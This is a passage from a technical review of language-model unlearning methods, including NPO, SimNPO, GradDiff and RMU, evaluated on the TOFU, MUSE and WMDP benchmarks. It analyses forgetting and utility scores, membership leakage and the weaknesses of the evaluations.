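*GRACE* (2026) distinguishes direct neighbours, which concern related entities, from indirect neighbours in the same domain. It points out that many datasets lack the structure needed to identify either, so it uses the examples' gradients to select retain data. It reports better results for GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU than earlier selection methods.

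Training on near neighbours of the forget set can also teach the model what it is supposed to forget, as Li and colleagues found on WMDP. The risk depends on how much the retain and forget sets overlap in content. Learning a neighbouring author's birthplace doesn't reveal the target author's, but a textbook chapter on viruses may contain much of the background needed to understand a hazardous paper. Generic text avoids this problem but does little to protect ordinary virology knowledge.

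If the aim is only to preserve general ability, a small amount of generic text may be enough. *RA$^2$* (2026) cut its retain set from 500 Wikitext examples to 25, repeating them to keep the number of presentations the same. MMLU accuracy was 56.6 per cent with 500 examples and 56.0 with 25. It was lowest, at 52.9, with 250, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. Among abilities close to the forget set, one score rose from 42 to 52 per cent with 25 examples and another fell from 56 to 48. The experiment used the paper's own unlearning method, so NPO may be more sensitive to the amount of text.

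Unrelated instructions overlap least with the forget set, and the KL term is more practical than the retain loss for such data. Its targets come from the original model, so it can use any collection of prompts, even one without good answers. The retain loss would train the model to imitate whatever answers the collection contains, which is an unintended change in behaviour. But the model's outputs on unrelated prompts show little of the damage to knowledge close to the forget set, so neither term can correct that damage well with this data.

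Collecting suitable text also takes time. *CURaTE* (2026) counts 6,594 retain examples across four benchmarks, 3,800 of them in TOFU, and argues that gathering such data delays the response to a deletion request. It proposes a method that needs no retain set. TOFU and MUSE supply ready-made retain sets, so their results don't account for the time needed to collect one.

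## Results on fictitious authors

The strongest evidence for bounded forget losses comes from TOFU. In experiments from 2024, NPO and SimNPO passed the benchmark's test of forgetting on ten and twenty authors, while gradient ascent and GradDiff failed by a wide margin. Newer runs on smaller models have not repeated this success, and their results differ on how much each method forgets and how much it harms the rest of the model.

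### The 2024 scores on Llama-2-7B-chat

Fan and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, averaging each method's Forget05 scores over five runs. In this comparison, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO include a retain loss, but gradient ascent does not. The refusal method trains the model to answer the forget questions with "I don't know".

| Method | Forget quality, Forget05 | Model utility, Forget05 | Forget quality, Forget10 | Model utility, Forget10 |
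|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | $1.87\times10^{-9}$ | 0.00 | $2.19\times10^{-16}$ | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | $3.60\times10^{-9}$ | 0.56 | $3.71\times10^{-15}$ | 0.54 |
| Refusal | $1.87\times10^{-9}$ | 0.57 | $2.86\times10^{-14}$ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

GradDiff's utility is within 0.01 of NPO's on both splits. Adding a retain loss is enough to avoid the total collapse in utility that gradient ascent causes, and the bounded loss instead affects forget quality.

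The overall utility score, however, does not reflect all of the damage. On Forget05, GradDiff's ROUGE recall on questions about real authors fell from 0.93 to 0.59, while NPO's fell only to 0.91. On the retained fictitious authors, recall fell sharply with every method, from 0.98 to 0.42 with GradDiff, 0.47 with NPO and 0.54 with SimNPO. Maini and colleagues measured 0.36 for Llama-2-7B before it had learned about any of these authors. Recall probably exaggerates the loss, because NPO's model still gave the recorded answers a length-corrected probability of 0.51, while the retrained model gives only about 0.15 to answers about authors it has never read about. Even so, using these methods to delete ten authors would badly damage the model's knowledge of the other 190.

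SimNPO's utility on Forget10 equals the original model's 0.62, although its recall on the retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.54. Higher scores on the other two question sets, real authors and general facts, offset this loss. The probability score rose from 0.44 to 0.54 for real authors and from 0.43 to 0.50 for general facts. Utility is a harmonic mean, so a small gain in a score near 0.4 can offset a large loss in one that began near 1. If the six scores on those two sets had stayed at the original model's values, SimNPO's utility would have been 0.58.

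### What the p-values can show

Forget quality clearly separates gradient ascent from NPO but provides little basis for comparing NPO with SimNPO. If we treat each average as the result of a single run, the standard approximation for 200 questions implies that NPO's 0.79 on Forget05 corresponds to a largest gap of about 0.065 between the truth-ratio distributions, or 13 questions. SimNPO's 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 0.045, or 9 questions, and gradient ascent's score corresponds to a gap of 0.32, or 64 questions.

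Forget10 has 400 questions, but Zhang and colleagues sample at most 300, and Fan and colleagues follow their evaluation setup. With 300 questions, NPO's 0.29 and SimNPO's 0.45 correspond to gaps of about 0.08 and 0.07.

An average of five p-values is also not a p-value. If four runs scored 0 and one scored 0.3, the average would be 0.06, and a method that failed four times out of five would appear to pass.

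The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is probably lenient here. It assumes independent samples, but the unlearned and retrained models answer the same questions. If an answer is easy to guess, both models tend to have a low truth ratio on it. This shared variation makes the two distributions more alike than independent samples would be, which raises the p-value.

Comparing whole distributions is better than comparing averages. On Forget05, the gradient-ascent model had collapsed, but its average truth-ratio score on the forget set was 0.66, the same as the retrained model's, and the difference was visible only in the shape of the distribution.

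A model can pass on forget quality and still be unusable. After Yin and colleagues applied Margin Calibration to a model unlearned with CRNPO, a variant of NPO, its forget quality was 0.79, the same as NPO's 2024 score on Forget05, but its utility was 0.04.

Dorna and colleagues compared 12 metrics on models that had not been through unlearning, and the truth ratio best separated those that had learned the forget set from those that had not, with an AUC of 0.95. It did much worse when they retrained unlearned models on the forget set. Its robustness score was 0.43, which means that the unlearned models regained the knowledge more than twice as fast as models that never had it; a score of 1 would mean they regained it no faster. A model can therefore have a good truth ratio and still regain the knowledge after a little training.

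### Forgetting most of the authors

TOFU's standard forget sets contain at most 10 per cent of the authors. Zhang and colleagues extended them to as much as 90 per cent, keeping at least 10 per cent as a retain set for evaluation. With equal weights on the two losses, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass the 0.05 threshold on Forget20 and Forget30. On Forget50 it reached only about $10^{-3}$, which was still much higher than the other methods.

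Raising the weight on the retain loss solved this. With a retain weight of 5 on Forget50 and 12 on Forget90, and the NPO weight left at 1, forget quality exceeded 0.05 and model utility exceeded 0.55 on both splits. Because the evaluation samples at most 300 questions, passing requires a gap below roughly 0.11, about the same as on Forget10. The earlier score of $10^{-3}$ on Forget50 corresponds to a gap of 0.16, so the higher weight had to reduce the gap by about 0.05.

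Larger forget sets need more protection partly because their runs are longer. With the usual ten passes in batches of 32, Forget10 takes 125 updates, Forget50 takes 625 and Forget90 takes 1,125. NPO only slows the drift, and a heavier retain loss repairs more of the damage at each step.

With a weight of 12 on the retain loss, NPO contributes a thirteenth of the total weight, and the rest is ordinary training on the 20 remaining authors. The retrained model comes from the same kind of training on the same 20 authors, so the retain loss may itself move the unlearned model closer to it. A run with the retain loss alone would show how much of the forgetting depends on NPO.

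Forget90 is better seen as a test of stability than as a practical use of unlearning. Retraining for that split takes five passes over 400 question-answer pairs, or about 63 updates, so unlearning for the usual ten passes takes 18 times as many updates as retraining. On Forget10, unlearning takes fewer updates than retraining, 125 compared with about 560. The long Forget90 runs still show that NPO can continue for many times the number of updates at which gradient ascent collapses, provided that the retain loss is strong enough.

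### Newer runs on smaller models

In July 2026, Yin and colleagues reported scores for 14 methods on Forget10 with Llama-3.2-1B. None reached a forget quality of 0.05, and the best scored about $10^{-3}$. Their evaluation used 200 questions, fewer than in 2024, so a stricter test can't explain the failure. With 200 questions, a model passes if the gap is below about 0.14, and the best of the 14 methods had a gap of nearly 0.2.

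Their forget aggregate averages four measures of remaining knowledge, so lower is better:

- the probability of the recorded answer
- ROUGE-L
- exact memorization, the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly
- extraction strength, which is higher when the model needs less of an answer's beginning to complete the rest

Dorna and colleagues had earlier ranked eight methods on TOFU with a different set of scores. Their forgetting score runs the opposite way, with higher values meaning less remaining knowledge. Their privacy score combines four membership tests and rises with similarity to the retrained model. Their utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers to the forget questions, and is scaled so that the original model gets 1.00. The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility.

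| Method | Forget aggregate, Yin | Utility, Yin | Forgetting, Dorna | Privacy, Dorna | Utility, Dorna | Overall, Dorna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.533 | 0.594 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.279 | 0.571 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.505 | 0.574 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | 0.357 | 0.470 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |
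| Retrained model | – | – | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

NPO removed more than SimNPO in both comparisons. In Yin and colleagues' runs, the NPO model still predicted 64 per cent of the tokens in the forget-set answers correctly and the SimNPO model 86 per cent, although many of those tokens are ordinary words that any model could guess.

NPO keeps nearly all of the model's utility in Dorna and colleagues' ranking, but in the 2026 panel it has the second-lowest utility of the 14 methods. GradDiff varies just as much in forgetting, removing almost everything in one comparison and leaving a good deal in the other. The scores are on different scales, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large reversals. The training settings probably matter as much as the choice of loss.

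SimNPO's first place also depends on how the overall score combines its parts. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes can give very different results, and their own results are an example. Without the privacy score, the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility would put GradDiff first at 0.87. NPO would score 0.68, and SimNPO would be sixth of eight at 0.48. The retrained model, which every method is supposed to imitate, would score only 0.47.

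The reversal happens because the forgetting score has no upper target. The retrained model scores 0.31, which SimNPO almost matches at 0.32 and NPO overshoots at 0.52. Only the privacy score penalizes overshooting, and it does so heavily. Zero is also the wrong target for the 2026 forget aggregate, because even a retrained model scores well above zero on ROUGE and answer probability.

The 2024 and 2026 results come from models of different sizes, but larger models did not forget more in Yin and colleagues' runs. NPO's forget aggregate was 0.296, 0.313 and 0.304 for models of one, three and eight billion parameters. SimNPO's rose from 0.533 to 0.664 and then 0.719, so the larger models retained more of what it was meant to remove. Utility scores for the smallest model can't be compared directly with those for the other two, because they come from different evaluation software. The 2024 and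 2026 experiments also differ in model family and training setup, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

Forgetting on the 1B model also increased with the size of the forget set. From Forget01 to Forget05 to Forget10, NPO's aggregate fell from 0.433 to 0.350 to 0.296, and GradDiff's fell from 0.480 to 0.388 to 0.357. If the number of passes was the same, the smaller sets received fewer updates. A small forget set is therefore not always easier to unlearn, since a fixed number of passes can be too few for 40 questions and too many for 400.

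### Choosing the checkpoint and the settings

Results depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the researchers score. Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at its peak forget quality, which favours gradient ascent over NPO, whose forget quality plateaus. Even with this advantage, gradient ascent failed on Forget05 and Forget10.

Selecting the best p-value is a bigger problem when two methods perform similarly, as NPO and SimNPO do. If two models are indistinguishable and the test's assumptions hold, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The p-value would then average 0.5 for a single checkpoint and 0.91 for the best of ten independent checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows with the number of settings and epochs tried. Fan and colleagues tuned NPO and SimNPO differently, so the inflation may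 differ between them. Averaging over five runs reduces the inflation only if those runs are separate from the ones used for selection.

Dorna and colleagues tuned without the retrained model, since a real developer would not have one. They gave each method 27 tuning trials and selected the settings using only memorization and utility scores. This rule is more realistic, but it is also biased, because it favors models that show less knowledge of the forget set even after they have fallen below the retrained model's level. NPO and GradDiff may therefore have low privacy scores partly because the rule selected settings that made them forget too much.

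### What makes TOFU favourable

TOFU's answers are only a sentence or two long, so NPO's weight can fall gradually over a run. On long passages, the weight can fall so fast that updates stop almost immediately.

The knowledge is also new to the model. Fan and colleagues taught it in five passes over 4,000 pairs, or 625 updates, then unlearned it with the same learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The forget set contains every example from which the model learned about these authors, whereas knowledge from pretraining is scattered through many documents, and later training may have built on it. Success on TOFU shows that a method can remove recent, shallowly learned knowledge, which is much easier than removing knowledge from pretraining.

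The retain set is worded unusually like the forget set and covers the same fictitious authors as the utility score, which makes the large losses of recall on those authors even more striking.

Researchers can use the retrained model as an exact target for judging finished runs and, if they choose, for tuning. Without it, they could not tell that a forgetting score of 0.52 overshoots and 0.32 does not.

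Forget quality is measured on paraphrased answers, but the questions keep their original wording. Unlearning trains on those same questions, so a model can learn to withhold an answer when a question is worded one way and still give it when the question is rephrased. Dorna and colleagues cite Doshi and Stickland, who found that simple paraphrases of the input could raise an unlearned model's knowledge score tenfold.

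## Results on books and news

TOFU tests a model on the same questions it was trained to unlearn. MUSE applies the forget loss to news articles or pages of novels, not to the test questions. NPO and SimNPO remove nearly all word-for-word recall of this text. On News, however, they leave much of the factual knowledge in place, and an outsider can still easily tell which articles the model was trained on.

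### What changes with running text

A MUSE passage has up to 2,048 tokens, and the forget loss lowers the probability of all of them, including the many that any model of English would predict. A batch of 32 full-length passages has 65,536 tokens, about fifty times as many as a batch of 32 TOFU answers of 40 tokens each. The News forget set has about 390 passages, so one pass over it takes about 12 updates.

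Few of these tokens convey facts. One News article reports that the United States supplied 69 per cent of Israel's arms imports between 2019 and 2023, and the matching test question expects the answer "69%". The forget loss lowers the probability of that figure after the article's own words, but it lowers the probability after the question only to the extent that the model uses the same parameters in both contexts.

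Another difference between the corpora is that a method can tell the forget and retain sets apart by style in Books but not in News. The Books retain set is a fan wiki, which shares its subject with the novels but is written like an encyclopedia. The News sets come from a random split, so they share a style and a range of subjects and differ only in the particular events they cover.

### Does NPO's brake work on long passages?

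The earlier length calculation showed that summing over 2,048 tokens makes NPO's weight vanish almost at once, while averaging barely reduces it. Lee and colleagues' formula uses the likelihood of the whole text, with $\beta=0.1$, which implies a sum, but their results fit some form of averaging much better.

With a retain loss, their NPO model ended with a PrivLeak of 105.8 on News, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.97. The forget articles had become far less likely than articles the model had never read. Suppose their log-probability fell by an average of 1 nat per token. If the loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, NPO's weight on the forget gradient would be about $2\times10^{-89}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the forget loss would have stopped affecting training long before the fall reached 1 nat. If the loss averages them instead, the weight would still be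 0.95.

The result for NPO without a retain term supports the same conclusion. After one pass over the News forget set, NPO scored zero on both sets of questions, as gradient ascent did. An averaged loss would produce this result because, with $\beta=0.1$, it roughly halves the update only once the typical token has become 22,000 times less likely. The model loses the ability to reproduce the passage, and probably to write English, well before then.

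Toufikuzzaman and colleagues got the opposite result on Books, where NPO left word-for-word memory almost intact, as a summed loss would. Their framework also constrains the retain loss and trains only small added matrices, which could also explain the result. Still, two experiments that both report "NPO with $\beta=0.1$" on long text may have used different losses. A summed loss stalls before the model forgets the text, while an averaged loss stays close to gradient ascent until the damage is severe. To slow unlearning at the same per-token fall as on a 40-token TOFU answer, a summed loss would need a $\beta$ of about 0.002 and an averaged loss a $\beta$ of about 4.

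SimNPO always averages, so it avoids this ambiguity, but its gradient weight also fell slowly on MUSE. Fan and colleagues searched values of $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.0, compared with 1.5 to 5.5 on TOFU. When the per-token probability has fallen to 0.15, the gradient keeps 26 to 56 per cent of its full weight at the MUSE settings, but less than 2 per cent at $\beta=2.5$. The MUSE results are therefore weaker evidence about strongly bounded losses than the methods' names suggest. Much of the protection against divergence had to come from the retain loss and the choice of checkpoint.

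### News: the text disappears and many facts remain

Fan and colleagues reran the benchmark's methods on Llama-2-7B and added SimNPO. NPO and SimNPO include a retain loss here.

| Method | VerbMem, forget set | KnowMem, forget set | KnowMem, retain set | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.29 | 62.93 | 54.31 | −98.71 |
| Retrained model | 20.75 | 33.32 | 53.79 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.14 |
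| GradDiff | 4.85 | 31.29 | 28.21 | 108.12 |
| NPO | 2.53 | 56.93 | 37.58 | 108.91 |
| SimNPO | 2.34 | 44.84 | 39.65 | 72.93 |

NPO and SimNPO both push word-for-word memory scores below the retrained model's. The retrained model never read the articles but still scores 20.75, because a sensible guess at how a news story continues shares some words with the real continuation. A score near 2 means the model's continuation has much less in common with the article than such a guess would.

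On questions about the same articles, NPO closed only 20 per cent of the gap between the original and retrained models, while SimNPO closed 61 per cent. In Lee and colleagues' own run, NPO scored 54.6 on these questions, with a 95 per cent interval from 47.5 to 61.5. This overlaps the original model's interval, which runs from 58.7 to 69.0, so the questions give only weak evidence that NPO removed any factual knowledge.

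SimNPO kept 71 per cent of the original model's score on forget questions and 73 per cent on retained ones, so its lower score on forget questions is little evidence of selective unlearning. GradDiff came closest to the retrained model on forget questions, with 31.29 against 33.32, but it lost about half of the original model's score on both sets of questions. Both models seem to have become worse at recalling BBC articles in general. This is unsurprising because the articles were split at random, so neither style nor subject shows which set an article belongs to.

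SimNPO outperforms NPO by only 2 points on retained questions. Lee and colleagues report intervals of about 6 points on either side for such scores, so this difference could easily be noise. The 12-point difference on forget questions is more likely to be real.

The gap between text and facts probably has two causes. The forget loss trains on the articles' sentences, so it acts directly on recitation and only indirectly on answers to questions. The retain loss keeps training the model on other BBC articles, which helps preserve whatever the model uses to recall facts from news. Neither experiment separates these causes. A run that also trained on questions about the forget articles would show how much the form of the text matters.

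How serious the gap is depends on who asked for the deletion. Lee and colleagues link word-for-word memory to copyright, and a publisher who objects to copying might accept a model that can still report what happened in the stories. A person who wants private details removed would not, because those details remain in the model.

Membership can still be detected in both cases. PrivLeak scores of 108.91 and 72.93 correspond to AUCs of about 0.98 and 0.81, so an outsider could identify the forget articles by the unusually low probability the model assigns them. SimNPO's score is the lower of the two but still far outside the accepted 5 per cent. In Lee and colleagues' News results, the PrivLeak closest to zero, 5.2, came from plain gradient ascent, whose model could not answer any questions. A collapsed model may assign about the same low probability to all articles, which would make the forget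 articles hard to distinguish.

The choice of checkpoints makes these comparisons less certain. Gradient ascent had already collapsed at the first evaluation, after about 12 updates, so a usable model could have existed earlier in that pass. The listed run lengths fit the benchmark's stopping rule as poorly on News as on Books. Lee and colleagues list ten passes for NPO with the retain loss, which ended at 40.5 on retained questions. To fit the rule, the score would have had to stay at 55.0 or above for nine passes and then drop by more than 14 points in the tenth. The two runs with a KL regularizer have the same problem. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, evaluated SimNPO after every pass and kept the best checkpoint, which gives it an advantage in addition to its separate tuning.

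The scores for NPO, at least, are reproducible. Fan and colleagues reran it and got scores within about 3 points of the original benchmark's on all three ROUGE-based measures.

### Books: style makes the separation easier

On Books, with ICLM-7B, SimNPO and NPO both scored 0.00 on word-for-word memory and 0.00 on questions about the novels, so the facts were removed along with the text, unlike on News. SimNPO retained more knowledge of the fan wiki, scoring 48.27 on questions about it, compared with 23.71 for NPO.

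Two other methods in the benchmark help to interpret this contrast. Both first train a copy of the original model further on the forget set until it overfits. The **task vector** method subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model. **Who's Harry Potter**, a method by Eldan and Russinovich, keeps the original weights and, each time the model picks a token, lowers the probabilities that the overfitted copy raised. The table gives the percentage of the original model's score that each method kept on the two sets of questions. SimNPO's percentages come from Fan and colleagues and the others from Lee and colleagues.

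| Method | News, forget questions | News, retained questions | Books, forget questions | Books, retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 52 | 100 | 49 | 111 |
| GradDiff | 49 | 49 | 0 | 16 |
| NPO | 85 | 73 | 0 | 34 |
| SimNPO | 71 | 73 | 0 | 72 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 33 | 51 | 94 | 95 |
| Task vector | 104 | 101 | 88 | 97 |

SimNPO is highly selective on Books but not on News, even though the novels and the wiki share subject matter, which should make Books the harder corpus. This may be because a model can lower the probability of narrative prose and dialogue while keeping that of encyclopedia entries. The questions may carry the same cues. A typical question about the novels is what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the answer is a line of dialogue, while a typical wiki question is about the spell for opening things. If the model responds to such cues, it has learned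 to fail on a kind of text, which is different from losing the facts in it.

The zeros are too low, since even the retrained model scores 28.9 on questions about novels it was not trained on. Its training data included the wiki, which covers the characters, and it can predict some of the words. A score of 0.00 means that no answer shared a word with its expected phrase, which can happen when a model no longer gives sensible answers to these questions.

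Training time may explain part of SimNPO's lead over NPO. NPO's single pass on Books was about 17 updates, while SimNPO could use the best of ten passes. The retain loss needs time to repair the damage from the first updates. GradDiff, also stopped after one pass, scored 10.7 on the wiki questions in the original benchmark and 0.13 in the rerun, so results from a model this close to collapse are not very stable.

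On Books, Who's Harry Potter shows the pattern seen on News. It cut word-for-word memory from 99.8 to 18.0, near the retrained model's 14.3, but kept 94 per cent of the score on questions about the novels. A method can therefore remove the text but keep the facts even if its loss does not lower likelihood. The task vector method barely changed anything on either corpus, although Lee and colleagues describe it in their introduction as especially effective at removing both kinds of memory. In the News rerun, it raised word-for-word recall from 58.29 to 77.42.

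SimNPO's PrivLeak on Books is uncertain because Fan and colleagues give −19.82 in their results table and −31.17 in their text. Lee and colleagues measured −30.8 for NPO, so SimNPO would be an improvement only if the table's figure is correct. Both SimNPO figures are well outside the accepted range.

PrivLeak is also harder to interpret on Books than on News. The held-out text comes from the Harry Potter books too, and Lee and colleagues note that differences between forget and held-out text can shift the retrained model's AUC away from 0.5. Who's Harry Potter has a PrivLeak of 56.5 on this corpus, and since its AUC can't exceed 1, the retrained model's AUC can be at most 0.64. If the retrained model's AUC is near that limit, a model on which the attack does no better than guessing would score about −22. The attack could then be doing no better than guessing on several models that Lee and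 colleagues label as under-unlearned, including the collapsed gradient-ascent model, which scores −25.0.

### Larger forget sets and repeated requests

To test larger requests, Lee and colleagues collected more BBC articles and increased the News forget set in steps from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. The score on retained questions fell as the set grew. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term already score zero at 0.8 million tokens, so only the versions with a retain term can show a decline.

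A larger forget set also increases the number of training updates. One pass over 3.3 million tokens takes about 50 updates instead of 12, so a fixed number of passes applies the forget loss about four times as often and can do more damage. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues kept utility high on much larger forget sets by increasing the weight of the retain loss. The MUSE result therefore shows that these settings scale poorly, but a heavier retain loss might have prevented some of the decline.

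The repeated-request test uses the same 3.3 million tokens but splits them into four parts, which the model unlearns one after another. Lee and colleagues cite the European Union's 30-day limit for deletion requests as the reason for this test. If a second request arrives 31 days after the first, the company can't process them together, so it has to start the second from a model that has already undergone unlearning. The score on retained questions tended to fall substantially with each request. The test measures only this score, so it doesn't show whether text from the first request stayed forgotten through the later ones.

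In Jang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, unlearning in successive chunks reduced the damage. Their chunks contained only about 6,400 tokens each, compared with 0.8 million in MUSE. They also stopped unlearning each chunk at a forgetting threshold, while the MUSE stopping rule depends only on retained knowledge and can let a run continue long after the model has forgotten the text. Continuing too long on each request may do more harm than unlearning in sequence.

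NPO also requires choosing a reference model for the second request. If the unlearned model becomes the new reference, every weight returns to 1, and the weighting limits the fall within each request but not across all of them. If the original model remains the reference, passages that earlier requests have already damaged start with smaller weights. SimNPO needs no such choice, because its weight depends only on the current model.

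Fan and colleagues repeated the sequential test on News with both NPO and SimNPO. At every request, SimNPO scored lower than NPO on forget questions and higher on retained questions. Removing the reference model may have helped, but SimNPO's tuning differed here as well, and both methods still start each request from a model that earlier requests have damaged.

### Later reruns and lower precision

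In Yin and colleagues' 2026 rerun on News with Llama-2-7B, most answer margins ended close to the retrained model's. This seems to conflict with NPO's high KnowMem score on forget questions, but the margin covers only one token per example, while KnowMem is based on the whole generated answer. They also report that Margin Calibration, with the same settings as on TOFU, made the forgotten News material harder to recover through further fine-tuning.

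Quantization can also undo unlearning, as in the failure that Dorna and colleagues cite, possibly because unlearning changes the weights so little. Ten passes over the News forget set take about 122 updates, and at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, AdamW moves a weight by at most about 0.0012 over those updates. If a group of weights lies between −0.05 and 0.05, four-bit storage covers that range with 16 values about 0.0067 apart. Fewer than one in five of these weights would then round to a different value than before unlearning, and the rest would match the quantized original model. With eight bits, the values are only 0.0004 apart, so a change of 0.0012 would survive.

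The calculation doesn't show how much text would return. The model learned the articles at the same learning rate, in five passes over the forget and retain sets, so four-bit rounding should also degrade some of that memory. A higher learning rate during unlearning would make changes large enough to survive the rounding, but even at the current rate, gradient ascent destroyed the News model in about 12 updates.

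## Results on biosecurity and cyber knowledge

Unlike TOFU and MUSE, WMDP targets knowledge from pretraining, and its forget set is only a sample of texts on the subject. NPO and SimNPO can lower accuracy on WMDP's questions to chance or near it. But in two of the comparisons below, they reduced the model's general ability more than RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. Gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU all ruined the model in a third comparison.

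### From forget texts to test answers

Lowering the likelihood a model assigns to a research paper affects its answers to test questions only indirectly. The forget loss changes the model's predictions for the paper's next words, whereas the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D after a question. The forget texts may not contain the fact being tested. Accuracy therefore falls only if the updates damage something the model uses for both tasks.

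Much of the overlap between the two tasks is ordinary science. A virology paper is full of terms, abbreviations and laboratory methods that any biologist knows, and the forget loss lowers the probability of all of them. Training on the Wikitext retain set does little to restore those probabilities. Wikitext is less similar to the forget texts here than MUSE's retained BBC articles are to theirs, which may be one reason NPO can lower question scores so much more here than on News.

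Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model from 2023 that all the tests below use, answers about 65 per cent of the biology questions correctly but only about 44 per cent of the cybersecurity ones. Unlearning can therefore lower its score by about 40 points in biology and 19 in cybersecurity before the score reaches the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With 1,273 biology questions and 1,987 on cybersecurity, the standard error of a score near 25 per cent is about one point.

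### SimNPO, NPO and RMU on biology

Fan and colleagues compared the three methods on the biology questions. They used plain biosecurity texts as the forget set and unrelated text as the retain set.

| Method | Error rate, WMDP biology | Accuracy, WMDP biology | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

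NPO and SimNPO forgot more than RMU by this measure, but they lost 15 and 11 points on MMLU, compared with 2 for RMU. Both methods must have damaged the model well beyond biology, because the ten MMLU subjects that concern biology or medicine contain only about 15 per cent of its questions. If a model fell from 65 per cent to chance level on all ten, its overall score would drop by only about 6 points.

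General damage also lowers the WMDP score, so part of the apparent forgetting may not be specific to the forget set. MMLU scores give a rough estimate of how much. After NPO, the model kept 19 of the 34 points (56 per cent) by which it had beaten guessing on MMLU. If general damage alone had reduced the biology score in the same proportion, the model would have kept 56 per cent of its 40-point margin over guessing and scored 47 per cent. It actually scored 26 per cent, so about 21 points of the fall were specific to the forget set's subject. The same calculation gives 26 points for SimNPO and 31 for RMU. By this estimate, RMU removed the most biosecurity knowledge selectively, even though its final accuracy was the highest of the three.

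SimNPO's 4-point lead over NPO on MMLU is easier to interpret, because both ended at the same WMDP accuracy. Both used a retain weight of 5, but SimNPO's length averaging makes the retain loss count for more relative to the forget loss, as on TOFU, unless the software also averages NPO's loss over tokens. The lead may therefore come from the retain loss's greater relative weight instead of SimNPO's lack of a reference model.

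### Three layers or the whole model

Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's better MMLU score to where it acts. RMU updated only layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model's 32, while NPO and SimNPO updated all of them. The explanation is plausible, since fewer changed weights leave fewer ways to damage unrelated abilities. But RMU also has a different loss. In simplified form, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\lVert h_\theta-c\,u\rVert^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\lVert h_\theta-h_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\big]$$

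Here $h_\theta$ is the vector of activations at one chosen layer for one token, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's vector for the same token, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far the forget activations should move along $u$. On forget text, every token's activations move towards the same meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little information about what the text says. On retained text, the activations should stay the same.

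RMU's forget term and NPO's are both bounded below by zero, but only RMU's has a definite end point. Its gradient with respect to the activations is $2(h_\theta-c\,u)$, which vanishes once they reach $c\,u$. RMU's retain term also resembles a KL regularizer more than a retain loss. RMU could therefore preserve MMLU because of its loss, its retain term, its choice of layers, or because it stopped at 32 per cent instead of 26, since the last few points of forgetting may lower MMLU the most.

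To test the two factors separately, researchers could run SimNPO and RMU on layers 5 to 7 and on the whole model, using the same texts. They should tune each of the four combinations separately and compare MMLU scores at the same WMDP accuracy. If the number of layers explains the difference in MMLU scores, SimNPO on three layers should preserve nearly all of the model's score, and RMU on the whole model should lower it by much more than 2 points. Repeating the three-layer runs at other depths would show whether any three layers will do. The researchers should also measure the total change in the weights, because whole-model runs may do more damage just by changing the model more.

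Some indirect evidence comes from Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*. Their method freezes the model and trains small added matrices in the attention parts of the last 16 layers. Before training, it records the activations that enter each of these parts on retained text and finds the main directions in which they vary. It then prevents the added matrices from responding to those directions. For an input $h$, the addition contributes

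$$\Delta W\,h=s\,BA\,P^{\perp}h$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the trained matrices, $s$ is a scaling constant, and $P^\perp$ removes the protected directions from $h$. If a retained input lies entirely within those directions, $P^\perp h$ is zero, and the addition has no effect on it.

The training loss combines a term that raises the likelihood of a prepared safe response, a plain gradient-ascent term that lowers the likelihood of the unwanted response, and an ordinary retain loss. The ascent term has no lower bound, and on WMDP it had a weight of 5, compared with 3 for the retain loss. Even so, MMLU fell only from 57.7 to 56.5 per cent, while biology accuracy fell from 63.6 to 27.3 per cent. On cybersecurity, accuracy fell from 44.7 to 27.7 per cent and MMLU was 57.5 per cent. An unbounded loss can therefore leave general ability nearly intact, at least for 300 steps, if something else limits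 the damage.

The restriction on the updates may not be the main reason the model retains its utility. Ju and colleagues removed one component at a time on TOFU's 5 per cent split. Model utility fell from 0.69 to 0.61 without the protected directions, but to zero without the retain loss, even with the restriction still in place. They did not repeat this test on WMDP, where the retained and forgotten material may overlap differently.

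Their results also include scores on harmless MMLU subjects close to each target. On subjects such as college biology and genetics, the model's score fell from 64.9 to 63.9 per cent. On subjects close to cybersecurity, it fell from 55.3 to 52.3 per cent, a larger drop than on MMLU as a whole. However, all the scores reported for the subjects close to cybersecurity are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests that they are based on only 300 questions. The 3-point drop would then be nine questions, too few to establish that the damage is concentrated there.

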